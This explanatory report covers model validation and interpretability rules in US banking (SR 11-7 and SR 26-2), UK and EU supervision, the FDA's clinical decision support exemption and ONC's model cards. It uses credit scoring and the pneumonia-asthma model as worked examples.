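Model validation is a bank's critical review of whether a model is sound and performs as intended. For fifteen years, US banks followed the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the letter that accompanied it. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

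Most of a validator's work is the same under the 2011 and 2026 guidance. Suppose a bank wants to replace its credit-card scorecard with a boosted tree ensemble that predicts who will default within two years.

### Conceptual soundness

The validator starts with the design. Under the 2011 guidance, this means reviewing the evidence for the chosen method and variables, comparing them with alternatives, and checking that the training data resemble the bank's customers. The old scorecard's points table listed the variables and their weights. The ensemble has no such table, so the validator needs a measure of feature importance.

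Suppose card utilisation ranks first, missed payments second and the branch that took the application third. The first two are easy to justify. The third might reflect local economic conditions, or a promotion at a few branches that attracted risky borrowers and has since ended. In the second case, the branch is a spurious feature. The validator can't tell from the ranking which explanation is right, but someone in the lending business probably can. The validator can also ask the developer to retrain the model without the branch. If accuracy barely changes, the developer can leave the branch out, though the model may then use the applicant's postcode as a substitute.

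The next check is how the output responds to the inputs. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended sensitivity analysis, in which the validator makes small changes to inputs and checks that the output stays within an expected range. They also recommended changing several inputs at once to find unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values. For the ensemble, the validator might set every applicant's card utilisation to the same level, record the average predicted risk, and repeat at other levels:

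| Card utilisation | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 4.0% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 9.8% | 9.1% |

Risk rises until applicants have used 70% of their credit limit, then falls slightly. Few credit analysts would believe that using up the rest makes someone safer. A few unusual applicants may be responsible for the drop, as with the bend in Bücker and colleagues' boosted model.

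The curve is an average, so it can rise all the way even if the model is wrong for some applicants. Suppose another recent credit inquiry raises the estimated risk by 2 points for 80% of applicants and lowers it by 3 points for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point upwards, which looks right even though the effect is in the wrong direction for a fifth of applicants. The validator has to look at the curves for individual applicants to find them.

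### Forcing risk to move in the expected direction

A developer can rule out such reversals with a monotonic constraint, which makes the prediction move in only one direction as a feature increases. If risk must not fall as feature j rises, the condition is

$$x_j \le x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_j, x_{-j}) \le f(x'_j, x_{-j})$$

where x₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, held fixed. It has to hold for every combination of those features, so it protects the fifth of applicants whom the average concealed.

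In a scorecard, the developer only has to make sure that the points never move the wrong way from one band to the next. A tree ensemble also needs limits on later splits. Suppose predicted risk must never fall as utilisation rises, and a tree splits applicants at 50% utilisation, with higher leaf scores meaning higher risk. XGBoost, the boosted-tree software, rejects the split if it would score the low-utilisation side at 0.3 and the high side at −0.1. It accepts the split if the scores are −0.2 and 0.4, but later splits could still break the rule. The low side might split again by account age and give new accounts 0.6, while the high side gives everyone 0.4. A person with a new account would then get a lower risk score after going above 50%. XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint of the original two scores, here 0.1, as a ceiling for later leaves on the low side and a floor for those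 on the high side. If every tree obeys the rule, so does their sum.

The constraint also makes explanations easier to defend. If an applicant's utilisation is higher than everyone's in the comparison group, the interventional Shapley value for utilisation can't count in the applicant's favour. This isn't guaranteed if the applicant's utilisation is only above the group's average, or if the bank uses observational Shapley values.

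An expert has to choose whether risk should rise or fall as a feature increases, and the data can make an obvious choice wrong. In the home-equity records that Bücker and colleagues used, months since the most recent missed payment is recorded as −7 for people who have never missed one. A rule that risk must fall as the months increase would make these people at least as risky as someone who missed a payment this month. The developer has to put −7 in a separate category before applying the rule.

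A constraint can also hide a problem in the data. If an error makes missed payments look harmless, the unconstrained model's curve slopes the wrong way, and someone will probably ask why. The constrained model flattens the curve, so missed payments drop down the importance ranking and the error stays in the data. It therefore seems sensible for a validator to ask for the unconstrained model too, even if the bank never intends to use it. Zhu and colleagues found that constrained models predicted better at other hospitals, which is a good reason to use constraints, but validators still need to look at what the constraints override.

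### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A model can use sensible features and still overestimate or underestimate risk. If it doubled every applicant's estimate, their ranking would stay the same, so a test of ranking would miss the error. A bank that uses the estimates to set interest rates or reserves needs to test both the ranking and whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period the developer did not use to build the model. Suppose the ensemble predicts an average default rate of 4% on 10,000 later loans, or 400 defaults, and 460 borrowers default. If defaults were independent, chance would usually produce between about 360 and 440. The true range is wider because a rise in unemployment affects many borrowers at once. The validator has to judge whether the excess comes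 from chance, a missing factor or a mistake in how the model combines its factors.

To narrow this search, the validator can divide the loans by the most important features and compare predicted with actual defaults in each group. If 50 of the 60 extra defaults came from people with accounts less than two years old, the model probably handles short credit histories badly.

The bank has to wait two years for complete results. For models with long horizons, the 2011 guidance also recommended early-warning measures. For this model, one such measure might be the share of borrowers who miss a payment in their first three months. Meanwhile, the bank checks that the model's input data remain accurate and that the bank's customers haven't changed.

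Credit officers' overrides provide more evidence. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated an override as a sign that the model has a limitation, and said that frequent or consistently successful overrides often mean that it needs revision. If officers approve 300 applicants whom the ensemble rated at 9% risk, and only 3% of them default, the officers had relevant information that the model lacked. Banks can't check overrides this way when an officer refuses someone the model would have approved, because nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid.

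Benchmarking compares the model with another one, such as a bureau score or the old scorecard. A disagreement needs investigating but does not show which model is wrong. The agencies also warned in 2011 that a close match can be falsely reassuring. Two models trained on the same flawed records may agree because they make the same errors.

### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced the full text, says that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

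The full 2011 text says that model users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a manager paid for loan volume has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people. The text recommends that people with no stake in the result do the validation. They need both technical skill and familiarity with the line of business, which are hard to find in one person. A statistician will notice the dip at 90% utilisation, while a credit analyst is more likely to know about the promotion at the branches.

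Feature importance is useful here because it gives the analyst, who may not be able to read the code, something specific to question. It is less useful if the developer chose the method and made the chart. SR 11-7 describes the developer as an important source of information, but not one to rely on alone. A cautious validator would recalculate the importance scores, perhaps with a second method.

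Validators need influence when they find a problem with a model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should either not use a model with significant deficiencies or use it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies kept effective challenge, conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring in the 2026 guidance. The new text is shorter and lets banks decide much more for themselves.

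| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Increases model risk | Increases inherent risk |
| Evidence of sound design | Theory, variables and data, with sensitivity analysis where appropriate | Design choices and data; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than theory for some models |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
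| Banks | All those the two agencies supervise, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from it | Examiners treated it as binding | No supervisory criticism for this alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside its scope |

The 2011 guidance already linked model complexity to risk, and the 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, adds a mention of interpretability measures. A boosted tree ensemble has no economic theory to evaluate, because the algorithm found its splits by searching the data. Under SR 26-2, the bank may instead offer, for example, a SHAP ranking or a comparison with a scorecard.

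This is realistic, but the two alternatives are weaker evidence than they may appear. The guidance does not define an interpretability measure or call for evidence that the measure is faithful to the model, so a bank could present a plausible chart from a method that misdescribes the ensemble. Benchmarking can also mislead, because a scorecard can agree with the ensemble on most applicants while using different features. The general instruction to critically analyse the quality of evidence would cover both problems if the validator knows to look for them.

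The larger change is in the consequences of not following the guidance. SR 11-7 was formally guidance, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. SR 26-2 includes a disclaimer that it does not set enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of models.

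The agencies also withdrew more specific documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the new text to national banks, rescinds a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and a booklet for examiners. The booklet, also titled *Model Risk Management*, defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. It told examiners to assess whether a bank's risk ratings for its AI models took explainability into account.

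### The incentive to choose a transparent model

Under the 2011 guidance, using a black box took a bank more work than using a scorecard, even if both performed equally well. The validator had to run more tests, the developer had to write more documentation, and an examiner might still object. SR 26-2 keeps the reasoning behind this extra work but lets the bank decide how much of it to do. Banks therefore have less incentive to choose a transparent model, but they still have some, because a validator can check a scorecard faster and a lender must still give accurate reasons for refusing someone credit.

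The 2026 guidance exempts some very simple models. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, covered any quantitative method that applies statistical or similar theories to produce estimates. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new definition is narrower, covering only "complex" methods and excluding simple arithmetic and rules without a statistical basis. As under the EU's AI Act, a points table written from experience would probably be excluded, while a short statistical scorecard is harder to classify.

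Generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or take actions) also fall outside the guidance. SR 26-2 applies to a boosted tree that scores applicants, but not to a language model that reads the applicants' bank statements and recommends a decision, even though the language model is much harder to explain. The Federal Reserve says banks should apply their own risk management and governance to such tools, and as of April the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI.

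The OCC has since given its examiners a separate framework, which calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026. The OCC (2026) says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, while SR 26-2 still provides the principles for other models. A bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, the agency given to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. The framework gives a bank little reason to prefer an interpretable model for its own sake. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of many factors a bank could consider, and the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

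Smaller banks are mostly outside SR 26-2 unless their models are unusually widespread or complex. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. But examiners may still ask them about AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, had reported in June that regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations. These questions will be easier to answer for a bank that can show examiners a points table.

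### British and European supervisors

Supervisors elsewhere have been more explicit about explainability. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and may consider interpretability, explainability and the potential for bias when assessing complexity. Models in higher tiers get more intensive validation, so an opaque model can take more of the validator's time.

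The European Central Bank revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added a part on machine learning. The guide covers models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, so an unjustified fall in estimated risk would leave the bank with less capital to absorb losses. The ECB expects a model's performance to justify its complexity and the bank to be able to explain the model adequately. The burden is therefore on the bank to justify a more complex model, which is not the case under SR 26-2.

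In *Managing Explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues consider what supervisors should do when a bank cannot fully meet such expectations. They note that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate or unstable, and that strict requirements may keep banks from using better-performing models. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models if banks manage the risks adequately. For capital calculations, supervisors could restrict such models to certain exposures or set a minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

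The floor is sensible because it limits the damage from errors that nobody can see. It suits capital better than lending decisions, because it can stop a bank from holding too little capital but can't help an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

Firms rely heavily on the methods whose weaknesses the paper describes. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms were using AI. The explanation method they reported most often was feature importance (72%), followed by SHAP (64%). Only about a third of firms using AI said they completely understood the systems they used, and nearly half said they partly understood them. Adoption had reached 86% by the next survey (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). In April 2026, the Bank of England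 wrote that its AI Consortium, a forum with industry, was working on explainability among other risks.

### Does transparency cost accuracy?

In the 2019 journal version of her paper, Rudin disputes the assumption behind tolerating black boxes, which is that they predict better. She notes that a finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If that set is large, it probably includes at least one model that a person can read. This is a reason to search for such a model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for every problem.

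She also argues that accuracy depends on the whole process of building a model. Analysts who can read an early version notice mistakes in the data, correct them and train a better model. A comparison that runs several algorithms once on the same finished dataset misses this benefit. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

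In a 2018 competition, FICO, the US credit-scoring company, invited teams to build a black-box model and explain it. For this it released the home-equity data that Bücker and colleagues later used. A team from Duke University and elsewhere, including Rudin, submitted an interpretable model instead. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe it in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

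The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as missed payments, inquiries and utilisation. Within each group k it adds up points for the features and converts the total into a partial risk r_k between 0 and 1. It then weights and adds the partial risks:

$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{j \in k} f_j(x_j)\Big), \qquad P(\text{default}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k r_k\Big)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and the b terms are starting values. An analyst can read each group as a small scorecard. Grouping also helps with correlated reasons, because several records of late payments contribute to a single partial risk and can't each rank lower on the list of reasons. The team also used monotonic constraints.

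The model classified a little under three quarters of the test applicants correctly, about the same as the neural networks and boosted trees the team tried. Bücker and colleagues later also found that complex models had only a slight advantage on these data. FICO gave the team a special recognition award.

However, the data favour simple models because credit bureaus had already condensed each person's history into 23 meaningful summaries. One of them, the external risk estimate, is itself a score from another model, so part of the prediction had already been made. A reader can trace the Duke model's predictions back to that score but can't see how the score was calculated.

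Broader comparisons have mixed results. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven more common methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. In *TabArena* (2025), by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, the explainable boosting machine ranked below the leading boosted-tree packages across 51 datasets. Newer methods may widen the gap. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, trained a neural network on millions of artificial datasets. It beat carefully tuned tree ensembles on real datasets with up to 10,000 rows, but it is harder to interpret than they are.

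Rudin is right that nobody should assume an interpretable model will be less accurate, but the evidence doesn't support assuming it will always be as accurate. A bank can measure the difference through the benchmarking that SR 26-2 suggests, if the validator compares the ensemble with a well-built additive model that has the same constraints. Outperforming an old scorecard is easier, and may only show that the bank should have updated the scorecard.

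A small difference in accuracy can matter to a large lender. Suppose 4% of borrowers default, each default costs $8,000, and a black box would avoid 3% of those defaults without reducing the number of loans. A bank that makes 100,000 loans a year would avoid 120 defaults and save $960,000, enough to pay for a lot of extra validation. A bank that makes 2,000 loans a year would save about $19,000, which might not cover the validator's time.

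## US rules on clinical software whose basis a clinician can review

US bank supervisors largely let banks choose between readable and opaque models. In US healthcare, whether a clinician can check the reasons for a software recommendation partly determines whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. This rule comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which exempted some clinical decision support (software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient) from the legal definition of a device.

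*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the FDA's interpretation of the exemption. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the law another way.

### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

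1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

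The first two criteria concern the data. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The third criterion rules out software that gives advice to patients or their carers. The FDA also interprets it to rule out software that gives the doctor a specific diagnosis or instructions, but accepts a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat.

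In 2022 this meant a developer had to offer a list of options even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, says such software is eligible for the exemption. Another law firm, Covington, points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law and has only promised not to enforce the device rules in this case. Covington's reading fits the text better, and the difference matters to developers because the agency could withdraw the promise without any change in the law.

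The same policy applies to risk scores. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart.

### What the clinician should be able to see

The FDA recommends four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. One of its examples is software that lists treatment options for kidney failure by matching a patient's record to clinical guidelines.

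| What to show | In the kidney example |
|---|---|
| Intended use, intended user and patient population | The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to understand the guidelines |
| Inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | Diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record |
| A plain-language account of the algorithm, its data and its validation | Which guidelines the software follows, and the studies behind them |
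| Information about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | How the patient matches the guidelines' criteria, and whether any expected input was missing |

For a statistical model, the requirement in the third row takes the most work to meet. The developer should summarise the general approach, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, and describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether they resemble their own patients. The developer should also report the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can identify groups of patients on whom the algorithm is untested or unreliable.

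The FDA's recommendations do not require the developer to show the calculation, and they are the same for simple, complex and proprietary software. A clinician can therefore "review the basis" of the software's recommendation by checking the inputs and the evidence for the model, even if they cannot follow its arithmetic, so on this reading a black-box model can be exempt.

In the fourth row, the FDA comes closer to asking for feature importance. It describes a tool that uses a patient's record to suggest follow-up after a routine mammogram. The developer trained the tool on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and clearly states its purpose, users and patient population. The tool is still a device because it does not adequately disclose which information it considers, and it does not show the clinician which key variables influenced the recommendation. It also gives no details about whether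 the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity.

The FDA does not specify how to identify those variables or how to show that the list is faithful to the model. The law may fill part of this gap, because a list that names the wrong variables does not reveal the basis of the recommendation. A developer who relied on such a list would arguably fail the fourth criterion even if the software displayed every item the FDA recommends.

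Covington notes that the 2026 version puts much more weight on usability. Developers should show the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, to avoid overloading the clinician. The FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests. It does not ask for evidence that clinicians who see the information notice when the software is wrong, though researchers have tested in experiments whether they do.

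### Urgent decisions

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency is concerned that automation bias may lead a hurried clinician to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because no alert appeared. Software that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device, whatever kind of model it uses.

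The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion, and critics objected that urgency isn't part of that criterion in the law. The limit fits the fourth criterion better, since a person without time to review a recommendation can only rely on it or ignore it. Covington says the FDA's approach to urgent decisions remains the same in practice. Cooley complains that the FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is thin support, but the claim that people check less when rushed doesn't seem to depend on that paper.

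The guidance does not say when a decision becomes urgent, so a developer whose model predicts readmission within 30 days would have to guess whether the FDA would consider it time-critical. The cardiovascular score would be a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant can benefit from the enforcement policy. But software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate and similar readings is a device, partly because the FDA considers the decision time-critical, and the guidance does not specify how far ahead that software predicts.

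The rule also applies regardless of how quickly a clinician can check a particular model. A doctor can add up a five-item points score in half a minute and may have known the evidence for it since medical school, but would need longer to make sense of an unfamiliar tree ensemble. Neither is exempt when used for urgent decisions, so the exemption gives developers no reason to choose the readable model for emergencies, where a quick check could be especially valuable.

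### A points score, a boosted tree and an image classifier

The FDA's examples settle the status of image classifiers, but not of points scores or boosted trees with SHAP plots. Developers of those two have to reason from the nearest examples.

With the intensive-care score of Zhu and colleagues, a doctor can easily see how the software reached its result, because the points for each measurement are visible. But the table of points alone would not satisfy the FDA's recommendations, which also cover the patient population, the validation results and missing data. Suppose a patient should score 29, but the blood urea nitrogen result, worth 7 points, hasn't come back and the software counts it as zero. The total is then 22, which understates the patient's risk. The software should tell the doctor that the result is missing.

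Even with all of this on screen, the score could count as a device. The FDA treats software as a device if it predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. A doctor who uses the score to prepare for a conversation with the family the next day has more time to review it, so the case for an exemption is better. The FDA also counts hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, so a version of the score that used such readings would probably fail the first criterion, even if its arithmetic is simple.

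Suppose a boosted tree ensemble estimates the risk that a patient with diabetes will develop kidney failure within five years. The average patient's risk is 10% and this patient's is 24%. A SHAP plot attributes 8 of the 14 extra percentage points to creatinine, 4 to age and 2 to blood pressure. The doctor notices that the creatinine reading dates from a hospital stay when the patient was badly dehydrated, and discounts the estimate. The doctor has reviewed the basis for the estimate, which would not have been possible with the 24% alone.

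The plot supplies the key variables that the mammogram tool lacked. If the developer also describes the inputs, data and validation, the product would probably meet the FDA's recommendations. The argument is weaker under the wording of the law. The FDA says clinicians benefit from understanding how the software's logic applied to the patient, but a SHAP plot shows how much credit each input received, not the logic, such as whether creatinine mattered only in combination with age. Another explanation method might also rank a different input first, as LIME did for Padmanabhan and colleagues' heart patient. A developer could make a safer case with a generalized additive model, because the contributions shown on the screen are the ones the model adds together to calculate its output.

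A large ensemble may also have trouble with the second criterion. An input counts as medical information about a patient only if well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed research, support its relevance to patient care. Creatinine qualifies, but the hour at which a nurse ordered the test probably doesn't unless someone has published evidence for it, even though it might predict kidney failure quite well. The FDA has in effect made the plausibility of the inputs a condition of the exemption. This should keep out some spurious features, but also valid predictors that medicine has not yet recognised.

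An image classifier fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image. Adding a heat map that shows which part of the image affected the result does not change this, and neither does using a readable method. Software that measured a mole in a photograph and applied a one-line rule about its diameter would also be a device.

Software that works from a radiologist's written report can pass the first criterion, because the report is medical information. The results of a legally marketed device used according to its labelling are generally medical information too. A developer could therefore build an exempt points score that uses an image classifier's finding as one of its inputs. The doctor could check every step of the addition but not see why the classifier flagged the image.

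### Opaque models as medical devices

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Depending on the risk, its developer may need the FDA's approval, may only have to notify the agency before selling it, or may need no review before sale. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions. Sepsis alarms and image classifiers can therefore reach hospitals as regulated devices even if nobody can interpret how they work.

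The exemption in effect replaces the FDA's review with the clinician's, which is reasonable if the clinician is able to review the software. For a complicated model, the FDA is probably the better reviewer because it can demand test results and has time to study them. The EU's AI Act adds its own transparency duties, which will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Developers have a stronger reason to explain their software than banks have under SR 26-2, because doing so can help them avoid device regulation. They also have a reason to overstate how reviewable the software is. A developer who concludes that a product meets all four criteria does not have to submit it to the FDA first, so a weak explanation may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. As safeguards, Congress excluded from the exemption any software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device,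 and it let the health secretary, after giving notice and taking comments, withdraw the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The model card rule for health records

Until recently, hospitals were also getting similar information under a second federal rule, which covered exempt software too. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for electronic health records. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

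ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in December 2023. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it applied to predictive tools, including AI, that a developer supplied as part of certified software. From January 2025 the developer had to give users 31 facts about each tool, which ONC called source attributes and most people called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the card also had to cover any use of specific demographic data and social determinants of health. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language version from within the record, and developers had to manage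 the tool's risks.

A model card describes the whole model and does not explain an individual patient's result, so it is more useful to a hospital committee deciding whether to buy a tool than to a nurse looking at an alert. It can also expose faults that a feature ranking would miss. In a letter to the federal government, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used algorithm for selecting patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated how sick Black patients were because they had less access to care and therefore tended to have lower costs. A ranking of its inputs could have looked sensible, since illness does raise costs. A card that accurately described the output as predicted cost would have given a reviewer something to question.

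### ONC's removal of the model card

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven others. One of the revisions would abolish the model card. ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the cards had improved patient care, for example by getting rid of deficient algorithms or prompting hospitals to test a tool on local data (Healthcare Dive, 2025). It also knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one. The agency argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, that companies outside the programme did not have to produce them, and that dropping them would encourage innovation.

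California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected in the letter of 27 February 2026. His office had begun asking hospitals about their algorithms in 2022. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally knew little about how the vendor had modelled the data. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this affected bias. Bonta also pointed to a separate federal anti-discrimination rule that requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and similar characteristics. This would be harder without the cards. He argued that ONC should improve the cards if they were hard to use.

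The letter also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People who join such a coalition are likely to say so, and they may value transparency without reading model cards. The coalition's use of its own model cards in 36 health systems is better evidence of demand.

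Neither side had good evidence on whether the federal cards worked. ONC proposed to abolish them less than a year after the deadline for providing them, leaving little time to study their effect on patients. The hospitals' complaints show that they needed the information, but don't show that this rule was providing it. ONC could have asked vendors how often users opened the cards, and surveyed the committees that buy the software.

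ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The final rule is much milder than the proposal. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. But from 28 December 2026 it abolishes the model card and the developer's duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, and some commenters said the cards' main readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms. The estimated savings of $1.55 billion are for the whole rule, not just the removal of the cards.

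Nonalgorithmic also reports that ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the anti-discrimination rule. This makes sense for a sepsis alarm, because the FDA treats it as a device. It is less convincing for software that meets the four Cures Act criteria, because such software is by definition outside the FDA's device rules. Its developer still has to let clinicians review its basis, and the FDA's recommendations cover much of what was on the card. But the recommendations are not binding, and no certification body checks whether the developer has followed them.

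A hospital can still write the 31 items into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and require an update whenever the vendor changes the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small practice that buys a standard record system may have to accept whatever the vendor discloses.

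## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

The FDA's exemption assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it. The best-known case of experts catching a fault this way comes from the mid-1990s, when a large US research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described what went wrong and applied a newer kind of readable model to the same data.

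### Why the project rejected its most accurate model

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The researchers also tried a method that produces readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Doctors consider these patients very high risk, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with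 asthma often seek care sooner.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they couldn't see what the networks had learned, so they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate them as safe to send home.

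The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but anyone could see the negative weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

### Right about the data, wrong about who can go home

A model can be both accurate and dangerous. In a hypothetical example, 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and 5% under intensive care, while 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. The hospital sends every asthma patient to intensive care.

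| | Death rate in the records | Death rate under ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 15% |
| No asthma | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on these records will correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients. If the hospital then uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the asthma patients will lose their intensive care, and at least 150 of every 1,000 will die instead of 50.

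Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the same care and the predicted death rate of 5% would match the actual rate. The model would also pass the back-testing that banks do. The problem is how the model is used, and Caruana notes that the real pneumonia model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, which is what the model predicts.

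Statisticians call this confounding by treatment. How visible it is depends on how many patients get the treatment. If a share p of the asthma patients goes to intensive care, their death rate in the records is

$$d(p) = 0.15\,(1-p) + 0.05\,p = 0.15 - 0.10\,p$$

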